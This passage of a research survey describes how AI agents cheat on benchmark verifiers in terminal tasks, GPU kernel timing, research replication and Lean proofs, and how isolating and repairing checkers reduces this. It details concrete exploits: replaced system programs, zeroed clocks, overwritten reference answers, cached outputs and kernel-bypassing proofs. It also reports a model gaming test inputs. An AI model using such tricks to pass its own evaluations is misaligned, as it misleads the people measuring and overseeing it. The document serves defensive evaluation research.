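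### Three kinds of attack on 102 tasks

Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They told each model to earn the reward without doing the work, under three conditions:

- **No hints:** The model received only the task and the instruction to cheat.
- **Known exploits:** The model also received descriptions of eight exploits from public reports.
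- **Tests visible:** The model received the verifier's source code and the output specification, but no descriptions of exploits.

Each model made three attempts per task under each condition. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first on the original shared machine and then with the checker in a separate container.

| Attacking model | No hints | Known exploits | Tests visible |
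|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% | 95.4% → 18.3% | 99.3% → 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% | 88.2% → 3.9% | 82.4% → 89.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% | 23.2% → 3.3% | 83.3% → 78.4% |

The starting rates are high partly because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that a weaker model could both solve and hack, so the rates don't indicate how common such weaknesses are across the benchmark.

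Separation works best against the known exploits because all eight depend on the agent and the tests sharing a machine. Most of them replace a program that the tests use, such as the shell or the Python interpreter. The others inject code into the test process or leave a background program that swaps the test script. None of these changes reaches the new container unless the output specification allows it. After separation, all three models did worse with the hints than without them, probably because the hints led them to try tricks that no longer worked. The results without hints therefore better indicate how an agent would do if it looked for its own way around the separated checker.

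Running the tests in a separate environment hardly helped when the models could read the tests. An agent that knows exactly what the tests check can often produce files that satisfy them without doing the work, and those files pass on any machine.

This matters because agents may be able to find the tests. Terminal-Bench is a public project, and version 3.0 gives agents access to the internet. Its developers tell agents not to look online for task-specific solutions or hints, and report that this instruction is "surprisingly effective". A more capable agent might also guess what the tests check without seeing them.

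GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks succeeded more often after separation when it could read the tests. The same thing happened on SETA, the collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, where its success rate rose from 80.6% to 86.5%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the share of tasks that Sol hacked at least once fell slightly in both collections, so it was succeeding more consistently on slightly fewer tasks. Tampering with the machine may have been less reliable than forging the output, the method that remained after separation. Sol may also have solved fewer tasks honestly while trying to cheat, which would raise its success rate because honest solutions don't count as successful attacks. The published rates can't distinguish these explanations.

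### A model decides what counts as a hack

An attack counts as successful only if it earns the full reward and a language model confirms that the agent cheated. The second condition excludes honest solutions. In an earlier experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the judging model classified 10% of the rewarded attack runs as honest.

The judge in Zeng and colleagues' experiment is GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also one of the three attackers. If it misses hacks, the reported rates are too low. The researchers' manual check of 49 environments was part of their earlier audit of unrepaired tasks, which used a different judging prompt, so it doesn't establish how accurate these judgements are.

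Separation may also make cheating harder for the judge to recognise, because a thin program that satisfies the tests can look like a poor but honest attempt, whereas a replaced system program is easy to identify as a hack. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be hacks that the judge missed. This is unlikely to explain a drop as large as 95.4% to 18.3%, but it makes small differences hard to interpret.

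### A submission that brought its own tests

One task asks the agent to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The bug is in a function that works out which inputs of a combined mathematical model affect which outputs. After separation, the tests ran in a fresh container, but the output specification still covered all of `/app/`. An agent could put its own tests in that directory, and they would replace the real ones when the files were copied across. This meant that part of the verifier V, in the earlier notation, had become part of the submission *a*.

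Two changes closed this route. The output specification was narrowed to the file that contains the faulty function, and the verifier received its own tests, which the agent couldn't replace.

The agent could still attack the tests from inside the permitted file, because the tests have to run the code in it. One attack disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from NumPy, a numerical library. The verifier then got its own comparison function, and the next attack overwrote that one. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. The fixes moved the comparisons into the tests, checked the answers independently and required every test to finish.

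Letting fewer files reach the checker can't stop these later attacks, because they come from the file the task asks for. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case in Terminal-Bench 3. An isolated verifier correctly applied an agent's patch and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the patch had turned off an internal check that the verifier relied on, and the run received full marks.

### The attacker-repairer loop

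Zeng and colleagues found the Astropy weaknesses with an automated loop in which one agent attacks a task, a second repairs it, and a third tries to solve it honestly. GPT-5.6 Luna runs the loop for terminal tasks. Luna is much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, passing 14.3% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 3.0 compared with Sol's 34.4%. The researchers wanted to know whether a weak model could prepare tasks for stronger ones.

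In each round, the attacker can read the tests and the output specification, and has up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a judge decides whether it cheated. The repairer then studies the attack and can change the agent's environment, the tests or the output specification.

A repair has to pass three checks before it takes effect:

1. A reviewing model checks that the repair doesn't weaken the tests, hide them or change the task.
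2. The verifier replays a stored collection of honest solutions, all of which must pass.
3. A new agent, which has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution, must solve the task.

If the repair fails, the repairer learns why and can try three more times. The loop normally ends when the attacker fails three times against a repaired task, or after 15 rounds.

The table shows how Opus 5 fared against the different versions of the 102 tasks. The last column gives the share of attempts that passed when the researchers asked Opus 5 to do the work honestly.

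| Version | No hints | Known exploits | Tests visible | Honest attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shared machine | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Repair loop without separation | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Both, with a fixed output specification | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Both, with the tests hidden from the loop's attacker | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
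| Full method | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Full method without the three checks | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Unlike the RECEIPT ablation, this experiment tests separation and repair both alone and together. When Opus 5 could read the tests, separation alone lowered its success rate by 3.2 percentage points and the repair loop alone lowered it by 6.5 points. Each closes routes that the other leaves open, and together they lowered the rate by 36.2 points.

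Separation alone worked far better against known exploits than 15 rounds of repairs on a shared machine. Repairs also had a limited effect on known exploits in June, when Zhong and colleagues used an earlier version of the loop that didn't separate the checker. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, their repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of successful exploits from 39.2% to 16.7% without hints, but only from 50% to 39% with publicly known exploits. Those exploits all hijacked the environment or the software that the tests depended on.

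With the tests visible, the loop reduced Opus 5's success by 33.0 points beyond separation alone when it could change the output specification, but by only 9.5 points when it could not. Much of the repair therefore depended on controlling which files reached the checker, as well as on improving the tests.

Letting the loop's attacker, Luna, read the tests also helped. When Zeng and colleagues withheld them from Luna, the repaired tasks were almost as vulnerable as tasks with separation alone to an Opus 5 that could read the tests. Luna probably couldn't find enough of the weaknesses without them.

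### How far repeated repairs go

Even after the full loop, when the models could read the tests, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 49.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.2%. A "robust" verdict from the loop means only that Luna failed to hack the task in a small number of attempts.

The remaining successful hacks were concentrated in particular tasks. Opus 5 hacked 71.6% of the tasks at least once, and about 88% of its attempts on those tasks succeeded. If each attempt had independently had a 63.1% chance of success, it would have hacked about 95% of the tasks at least once. The loop seems to have fixed some tasks almost completely but left weaknesses in others that Opus 5 could exploit nearly every time.

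Improvement also slowed as the loop continued. Opus 5's success with the tests visible fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 72.9% after five rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen.

Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a simpler method that collects up to 15 successful attacks and then makes a single repair. With the same checks on the repair, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts when it could read the tests. The comparison somewhat favours the loop, because the simpler method cost about a sixth as much in model use.

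The Astropy task suggests why repetition helps. The single repair gave the verifier its own tests but left them dependent on NumPy's comparison function. The loop exposed this weakness only after it had blocked the easier attack of submitting fake tests. Opus 5 beat the single repair in all three attempts but failed all three against the loop's final version. This is encouraging, but three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%.

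### A list that left out a necessary file

The loop made the opposite mistake on a task that asks the agent to build an image classifier. In the first round, the attacker passed by looking up the answers by image filename. The repairer then added checks that depended on what the images showed, and narrowed the output specification from all of `/app/` to the expected output files.

All 11 stored solutions still passed. But a new honest agent then wrote a program that needed a helper file, `cli_tool.py`, which wasn't on the list. The program worked in the exploration environment but failed in the verification environment because the file was missing.

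The third check caught this false rejection, and the repair didn't take effect. The repairer learned which file was missing, added it to the list, and kept the new image checks. All 11 stored solutions and another new solution then passed.

The 11 stored solutions offered limited protection against false rejections. Even if they had been a random, independent sample of honest solutions, 11 passes would be compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 24%. Stored solutions may also resemble each other. The corrected list could still exclude an honest solution that puts its helper code in a file with a different name. Where possible, it is safer to accept a whole directory for the agent's code and keep the tests where the copied files can't overwrite them.

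### Stricter tests can reject honest work

Without the three checks on repairs, honest attempts by Opus 5 passed 71.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the full method and 93.1% on the original tasks. Attacks also succeeded slightly less often. A verifier that rejects nearly everything will stop many attacks, so a lower attack success rate isn't enough to show that a repair is good.

The damage appeared quickly. After two rounds, honest attempts passed 74.8% of the time without the checks and 92.8% with them.

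Replaying stored solutions seems to have contributed most. When Zeng and colleagues removed that check alone, the pass rate for honest attempts fell to 87.6%. Removing the new solver alone left the rate practically unchanged at 91.5%, although the solver had caught the mistake in the image-classifier task. Such mistakes could be rare, or the other checks could catch most of them. The differences are also small enough that they may be partly due to chance.

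The earlier loop was harder on honest agents. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task asked the agent to debug a program for logistic regression, a common statistical method. To stop agents from faking a sign that the calculation had finished, the repairer added tests that compared its intermediate steps with those of a reference program. These tests rejected agents that had legitimately changed the calculation, for example by adding a penalty for overly complex models.

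Some lost passes may not be false rejections. Zeng and colleagues count an honest attempt as passed whenever it earns the reward, without asking a judge how the agent earned it. If an agent cheated in one of these attempts without being told to, a better verifier would correctly reject it and lower the pass rate.

### Mixed results on generated tasks

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 155 SETA tasks. For Opus 5 without hints, separation lowered the success rate from 90.1% to 62.8%, and the loop lowered it further to 35.1%. With the tests visible, the rate fell from 98.9% to 95.1% and then to 74.2%.

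Separation without hints helped less here than on Terminal-Bench. Weak tests are a likely reason. In some tasks that Zeng and colleagues inspected, agents passed with made-up reports, artificial media files or "recovered" files that contained little more than the expected marker.

The repairs also caused more honest attempts to fail. Between separation and the final version, their pass rate fell from 96.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

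One SETA task shows how the output specification and limits on running code can work together. The agent must repair a program that manages several worker processes. When told to shut down, the program should give the workers time to finish, then forcibly stop any that don't respond. The first attack faked log entries for the workers' shutdown. The repairer made the verifier observe the processes directly and narrowed the output specification from `/app/` to the manager program.

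Later attacks used the permitted program to rewrite or impersonate the workers during the test. The final repair ran the program under an account with limited permissions, so it couldn't modify the original worker scripts. Opus 5 had succeeded in all three attacks on the separated task, but failed in all three after the final repair. Its honest solutions passed every time.

### Installed packages and running services

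An honest solution may need a library that the agent installed while exploring, and will fail in a clean container that lacks it. Harbor's *convert-separate-verifier*, a set of instructions for moving Terminal-Bench 3 tasks to a separate checker, has the agent list such packages in a text file. The verifier then installs them itself. This also avoids copying the agent's own version of a library, which the agent might have altered.

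The instructions forbid agents from submitting an installation script, because the script would run with the verifier's privileges. A list of package names gives the agent much less freedom, but the operator still has to trust the source the verifier downloads the packages from.

Running services are harder to transfer, since Harbor copies only files. Suppose the task is to configure a database server, and the tests send it queries. The operator could start a new server from the agent's configuration files, but this changes the task, because the agent would then have to produce a configuration that works from a fresh start, not just leave a working server running. For some purposes that is a better test, but it would fail an agent that did only what the original instructions asked.

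The operator could instead copy a snapshot of the database. The snapshot preserves the agent's honest changes, but also any data the agent planted. A third option is to take measurements before the agent's environment shuts down and send only the results to the verifier. This is safe only if the agent can't alter the measurements or the program that makes them.

A few tasks leave no useful evidence in any file. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. They conclude that no change to the tests can fix such a task, and that its designers would have to rebuild the environment so that the verifier can observe what happens on the underlying disk.

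## Programs that must be run again: GPU kernels and research code

A verifier has to run a program to measure its speed. The agent's code then runs inside the clean environment, where it can interfere with the measurement. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from programs for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. A GPU kernel is a low-level program that carries out one parallel computation on such a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers.

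*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides 250 tasks that test whether language models can write good kernels. Each task supplies a working reference program in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and asks for a faster replacement. The verifier has to check both correctness and speed, because a kernel could run fastest by returning an empty table, and a correct kernel that is slower than PyTorch is of little use.

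The original verifier compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs. It then runs each program three times to warm up and 100 more times against the clock. The speedup is the reference's average time divided by the submission's. For *N* tasks, the benchmark's score is

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above *p*) / *N*.

With *p* = 1, the score is the share of tasks on which the model beat PyTorch.

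### Moving the clock out of reach

In the version of KernelBench that Zhong and colleagues attacked, the timer ran in the same process as the submitted code, so a submission could replace the clock with one that always returned zero. The verifier would then report an infinite speedup. A fresh container doesn't prevent this, because the submission replaces the clock after the replay has started. Atinafu and Cohen's agents had similar control over the script that computed their score.

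An agent can also fake a speedup by slowing down the reference instead of tampering with the clock. One attacking agent that could read the verifier's code made the reference do pointless work before each timed call, which led to a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Agents with access to the code found this trick twice, but no agent without access found it in 49 attempts on the same task.

For 53 of the simpler KernelBench tasks, Zeng and colleagues therefore put the verifier in its own container, as they had for terminal tasks, and moved the timing to an external profiler, which records how long the GPU works. GPT-5.6 Terra then ran their attack-and-repair loop. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on the original tasks, after separation, and after the repairs. The "known exploits" are seven kinds of attack from earlier runs on KernelBench.

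| Model | Attacks, no hints | Attacks, known exploits | Attacks, verifier visible | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% → 0% → 0% | 88.7% → 0% → 0% | 95.6% → 96.9% → 62.9% | 95.6% → 98.7% → 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 3.1% → 0% | 67.9% → 3.8% → 0% | 98.1% → 92.5% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 100% → 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% → 1.3% → 1.9% | 27.7% → 0.6% → 0.6% | 64.2% → 74.2% → 44.0% | 92.5% → 92.5% → 90.6% |

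Separation with external timing nearly eliminated successful attacks by models that couldn't read the verifier. If the attempts are independent, zero successes in three attempts on each of 53 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.9%. Zeng and colleagues introduced the container and the profiler together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

These rates also leave out modest cheating. An attack counted only if the verifier reported a speedup of at least ten times, so a faked doubling of speed would count as a failed attack, even though it would be a large advantage on a public ranking. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models, and even the best one's kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

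When Sol could read the verifier, separation made no difference, and after the repairs it still cheated successfully in 62.9% of attempts and at least once on 90.6% of the repaired tasks. KernelBench tasks share most of their evaluation code, so one remaining weakness can affect nearly all of them. This overlap also makes repairs easier to share, and Zeng and colleagues let the agents working on different tasks exchange notes. The loop cost about $4.42 per task in model use, compared with $1.45 for terminal tasks.

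### An earlier zero, and the honest kernels it rejected

In June, Zhong and colleagues reported that their repairs cut the success rate of attacks based on published exploits from 62% to 0% on a KernelBench task about matrix multiplication. They had generated the attacks once and scored the same stored kernels against each version of the verifier. This result looks much stronger than the October one, but the attackers could not adapt to the repairs, whereas in October new agents attacked each version.

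The June repairs also had a serious error, later corrected, that made the final verifier reject every honest solution in the test set. Along with the exploits, the repairs blocked PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code, which the task instructions show as the normal way to submit a kernel. Zhong and colleagues had checked each repair only against the reference solution, which never uses that method.

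The researchers then had a model relax two of the new rules. Honest solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro again passed 98% of the time, and those by Claude Opus 4.7 passed 92%, while every stored attack still failed. One of the relaxed rules had isolated each trial in its own process or thread, which interfered with honest kernels that communicated directly with NVIDIA's mathematics library. Even isolation can therefore cause false rejections.

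### Five repairs to one averaging task

One of the 53 tasks is to find a faster way to average a very large table of numbers along one dimension. Zeng and colleagues describe five attacks on this task, each followed by a repair that passed their checks.

1. The agent overwrote the saved reference answers with zeros and submitted a kernel that returned zeros. The repairer narrowed the output specification to the solution file. *A submission must not be able to change the answers that the verifier compares it with.*
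2. The next kernel read the saved answers and returned them as its own. The repairer made the verifier run the submission before the reference program. *A program can't copy answers that don't exist yet.*
3. The submission then rewrote the reference program while it was running. The repairer gave the submission an account with limited permissions and a separate folder, and protected the reference code. *The tested program needs permission to do its own work, but not to change the test.*
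4. The kernel next returned correct results during the initial check and cheap zeros during timing. The repairer made the verifier check the output of every timed call. *The verifier has to check the same calls that it times.*
5. Finally, the kernel computed the right answer once, stored it and returned it on every later call. The repairer changed the input on every call. *A stored answer is useless if the question changes.*

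Some of these weaknesses can also cause false acceptances by accident. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write kernels, found that an early KernelBench verifier ran the reference first and then let the tested kernel reuse the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the memory already held the correct values for the rest. *Kevin* also solved this by running the tested kernel first.

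*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a kernel that filled the output with correct values during the setup run but did nothing in the timed runs. This happened because the code that sent work to the GPU was missing a setting, which could easily be a programming mistake.

### Why a clean start doesn't stop a program from storing answers

The last attack works even if the operator restores a perfect snapshot before the test. Let *x_i* be the input on call *i*, *y_i* the output, and *m_i* whatever the program has stored by the end of that call. Each call then has the form

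(*y_i*, *m_i*) = *a*(*x_i*, *m_(i−1)*).

The clean snapshot guarantees that *m_0* contains nothing from exploration, but it doesn't restrict *m_1*, which the submission creates during the replay. If every call uses the same input, the program can compute the answer once, store it, and return it on later calls.

In a hypothetical example, a kernel that computes an average on every call takes 10 milliseconds per call, while returning a stored result takes 0.05 milliseconds. The program computes the average during the first warm-up call and stores it. All 100 timed calls then return the stored average, which is correct, so the verifier reports a speedup of 200 times.

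Changing the input for each call is simpler than restarting the program, which would require repeating the start-up and warm-up every time. Each input for the averaging task takes up about 8 gigabytes, so the repaired verifier creates one, uses it and deletes it before creating the next. It gives the submission and the reference the same sequence of inputs to keep the comparison fair.

The inputs should also be hard to predict, because if they can be worked out in advance, the submission might contain precomputed answers. Zhong and colleagues' verifier used unpredictable seeds, the starting numbers for a random number generator. An operator can draw a new seed for each replay and save it so that others can repeat the test on the same inputs.

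Some kernels detect a repeated input by its location in memory. *CANN Bench* (2026), a kernel benchmark for Ascend AI chips, has options to vary an input's location as well as its contents. SOL-ExecBench clears the GPU's fast temporary memory before each timed run, but that alone wouldn't remove an answer stored elsewhere.

*KernelGenBench* (2026) tests whether a submission's output depends on its kernel. It runs the submission normally, then runs it again with the kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the output is the same both times, the verifier flags the submission as cheating.

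A test like this might have caught the attack that survived all five repairs. Terra had failed three times to beat the repaired averaging task, so the loop marked the task as robust. Opus 5 then beat it by doing the calculation on the CPU and sending only tiny jobs to the GPU. The external profiler, which the submission couldn't reach, measured only those jobs and reported a large speedup. A second clock, also outside the submission, could time the whole call, including the CPU work.

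*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) comes closer to this by testing kernels inside a complete AI framework. It runs the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel can't reach.

### Fresh inputs with the same weakness

New random inputs don't help if they all share a property that makes the task easy. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a faster version of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's standard test used only inputs between 0 and 1, so there were no negative numbers to replace. The model wrote a kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed with a reported speedup of 374 times.

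The models in this study each wrote their kernels in a single response, without using a machine to explore, so there was no altered environment to discard and clean replay would have made no difference. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negated input values. They kept the table sizes the same, because writing a kernel for one size is a legitimate way to make it faster.

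They also made the comparison fairer by switching on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch, which sped up the reference. Together, the two changes lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. The hidden tests affected 11.6% of the problems, and the faster reference accounts for most of the fall. On tasks that combine several operations, most of the apparent success came from the slow reference rather than from cheating. The faster reference lowered the average on those tasks from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85.

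### Rerunning an agent's research

Clean replay also works for research code, where the submission has to produce a scientific result instead of a fast answer. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agent could read the paper but couldn't use its authors' code, and had to submit its own with a script called `reproduce.sh` that ran all the experiments.

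When the agent finishes, the operator copies its submission to a fresh virtual machine with the same type of GPU, and runs the script there. A language model then grades the submission against a detailed list of criteria that the researchers wrote with one of each paper's authors. The 20 lists contain 8,316 criteria of three types:

| Type of criterion | What the judge decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
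| Code development | Whether the code appears to implement a method correctly | Source code and the script |
| Execution | Whether a particular experiment ran | Source code, the script and its log |
| Result match | Whether the results support a finding in the paper | The script, its log and files that the rerun created or changed |

A results table left over from exploration doesn't count towards a result match. A submission without a script gets no credit for execution or results.

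However, the script could run a program that writes the paper's published numbers into a new file. That file would count as evidence because the rerun created it. The judge isn't given the full source code when it grades results, so it could miss this. It is given the code for the other two types of criterion, so an agent that cheated this way should still lose points there. The judge agreed with human graders on about 83% of criteria, and Starace and colleagues recommend testing future judges with deliberately deceptive submissions.

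A rerun can't detect copied code, so the researchers also searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, such as those with the original code, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

The best agent in the main experiment, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work. The agent results are for models from early 2025 and are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

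### When the computation is too long to repeat

The rerun was a small part of PaperBench's cost. Starace and colleagues allowed each script 12 hours, but the scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. A 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in model use, and grading cost another $66. The scripts finished quickly partly because the agents achieved so little. Reruns would take much longer for a better agent that submitted full experiments.

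Starace and colleagues also offer PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that skips the rerun and grades only whether the code looks right, for about $10 per paper. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used it because the full evaluation was too slow and expensive. But o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.48, so Code-Dev is a poor substitute for running the code.

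Training a large model can take too much computing to repeat on one machine. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the check among many people. They published the training data, code and regular snapshots of a small language model. An auditor can replay a single training step and compare the result with the published record, and the whole run matches if every step does.

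A partial audit is much weaker. Auditors who check a random 1% of the steps have a 1% chance of catching a single altered step, and about a 40% chance of catching at least one if 50 were altered. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of training data can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

### Different numbers from the same program

This kind of audit requires two machines to produce exactly the same numbers, and they often don't. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would give 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) would give 1010. A GPU splits a long sum into many parts and combines them, and another type of GPU may combine them in a different order.

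*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a single GPU can usually repeat its own results, but different GPU designs may run different kernels for the same operation. Using the same random seed doesn't solve this, because different chips can also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Tiny differences can grow during training, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing one bit of a model's starting values led to a very different trained model.

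Donaghy and colleagues get identical results by fixing the order of every sum and using a random number generator that works the same way on all supported hardware. These methods slow the calculation down, and the original run has to use them too, so an operator can't apply them to work an agent has already finished.

When checking a kernel, the verifier can accept small numerical differences. Zhang and colleagues allow a tolerance of 0.001, because requiring identical digits would reject correct kernels that add numbers in a different order. However, a generous tolerance can let a kernel gain speed by calculating less precisely.

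Speed also depends on the hardware. On tasks that combine several operations, DeepSeek-R1's kernels ran faster than PyTorch 36% of the time on one type of NVIDIA GPU and 47% on another. A verification environment with the wrong GPU could therefore reject a kernel that is faster on the intended GPU. Even on the right GPU, repeated timings vary slightly, so Zeng and colleagues accept a legitimate kernel that reaches 95% of the reference speed.

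A rerun of research code can confirm a finding without matching the published figures. For example, one PaperBench criterion is whether removing part of a forecasting method lowers its average score, as the original paper found. If the effect is small, though, it may appear with one random seed but not another. Repeating the experiment with several seeds is a fairer test, but ten seeds take about ten times as much computing as one.

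## Formal proofs: checking again from a fresh kernel

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. The check uses no timing measurements or random seeds, so it should give the same result on any machine with enough time and memory. The operator has to supply only the theorem's statement because all theorems can share one proof checker, whereas each terminal task needs its own tests.

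AI systems mostly write these proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains more than 250,000 theorems, according to *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a description of the company Axiom Math's proof-checking service.

### A small checker inside a large program

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, proving that *a* − *b* = *a* whenever *b* = 0 means constructing an object whose type is that claim. People usually do this by writing tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", and Lean runs them to build the object. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks the object. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid object, the kernel rejects it.

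The rest of Lean is much larger, and users can extend it with their own code. This code can run while Lean compiles a file, and without further protection it can do anything the user's account can, such as edit other files. It can also add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel.

Successful compilation on the agent's machine is weak evidence. The agent may have changed its copy of Lean or Mathlib. Even an unaltered copy will compile a file that contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing step, or one that proves an easier theorem than the operator asked for. The file may also declare the desired result as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Xin and colleagues report that AI-generated proofs commonly fail in these ways.

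### Twelve incorrect proofs that passed

A tool can accept a wrong proof even when nobody has tampered with anything. In *LeanTree*, Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025) ran an automated prover on MiniF2F, a set of 488 problems from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses. They used the Lean REPL, an interactive tool that lets a program try one tactic at a time and see what remains to prove. The REPL accepted 12 incorrect proofs because it did not send the results of each tactic to the kernel.

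One of the 12 concerns an invertible function with σ(*x*) = 5*x* − 12. The task is to show that *x* = 47/24 if σ(*x* + 1) equals the inverse of σ at *x*. The claim is true, since 5(*x* + 1) − 12 = (*x* + 12)/5 has that solution. But the proof left a gap that Lean couldn't fill, and the ordinary compiler rejected it. Kripner and colleagues avoided counting such proofs by rechecking every result in Lean itself.

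The REPL's developers later made it check the whole proof after every tactic. This stopped the false acceptances but caused false rejections, much as the early KernelBench repairs did. When a proof splits into two branches, the REPL handles each branch separately, so the other branch always looks unfinished and the check fails. *LeanTree* instead checks only the part that each tactic adds.

Kripner and colleagues also found gaps in two proofs of university competition problems that the developers of the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had published. Both proofs used a library-search command that has the same effect as `sorry` if left in the finished file. Kripner and colleagues suspect that the smaller version of the model learned to exploit this command during training, which might explain why it sometimes beat the larger one.

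### What each checker certifies

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious proofs, which may be designed to deceive the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. Each check in the table adds to the protection provided by those above it.

| Check | What it catches | What the user still has to trust |
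|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor, or a build without warnings | Gaps in the theorem itself and honest bugs in tactics | The imported files and their axioms |
| A list of the axioms used | Gaps anywhere in the proof's dependencies, and custom axioms | That nobody has bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker | Theorems that code added without the kernel's approval | The compiled files, the safety of the build and the meaning of the statement |
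| Comparator | Hostile code in the build and changes to the statement | The operator's own statement, the sandbox and the kernel |

lean4checker reads the theorems and proofs that Lean saved during compilation and sends them through the kernel again. If they all pass, it certifies that the "environment" is sound. In Lean, this word means the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems currently loaded, not the machine. An agent that has to settle a famous conjecture could submit a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and lean4checker would correctly find nothing wrong with it.

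SafeVerify, an adaptation of lean4checker, also checks that the submission proves the intended statement. According to its page on Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, it compares the operator's compiled file, which has `sorry` in place of each missing proof, with the agent's compiled file. Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, serves the same purpose but also compiles the files, which SafeVerify leaves to the operator.

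Rute (2025) wrote in the Lean community's chat forum that such a tool may reject a few valid proofs that it can't handle, but it must never accept an invalid one.

### Three containers for 492 conjectures

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026), of the AI research organisation Epoch AI, tested language models on 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. One conjecture is that the remainders left when 1², 2², and so on up to *n*² are each divided by *n* never add up to more than (*n*² − 1)/2. A model proved this at a cost of $86. Models could also disprove conjectures, and one model did so with a counterexample at 550,172.

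The agent has a command line on a machine with Lean installed, so it could alter Lean, Mathlib or the statement. Adamczewski splits each attempt across three containers, none with network access:

1. In the agent container, the model searches for a proof. Only the text of its Lean file leaves this container.
2. The compile container has a clean copy of Lean and turns the text into a compiled file. Any code in the submission that runs during compilation runs here.
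3. The scorer container compiles the operator's own copy of the statement, receives the compiled submission and runs SafeVerify on the pair.

With a proof, the operator can finish running the agent's code in the compile container and then check the result elsewhere. That separation isn't possible for a submitted GPU program, which has to run while the verifier is timing it.

The scorer needs both the clean containers and the kernel replay. SafeVerify normally replays the submitted file but not the libraries it imports, so the scorer has to use a copy of Mathlib that the agent couldn't edit. The replay is still necessary because even a clean copy of Lean would compile a file that bypasses the kernel.

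### Two containers for 68 Erdős problems

In September 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Comparator for 68 harder conjectures. They come from mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The agent works in one container, and Comparator checks its Lean file in another.

Comparator compiles the operator's statement and the agent's file in separate sandboxes that tightly limit where each compilation can write. It converts both results to a simpler format, then compares and replays them outside the sandboxes. Reservoir's *Comparator* page explains that the program avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly because a sophisticated attacker could use a malformed one to attack the checker. SafeVerify does load compiled files, so *OEIS Open* is in principle vulnerable to this attack.

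The two benchmarks list the same six classes of attack.

| What the agent might try | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Alter Lean, Mathlib or the statement on its own machine | Only the Lean source text crosses to the clean container |
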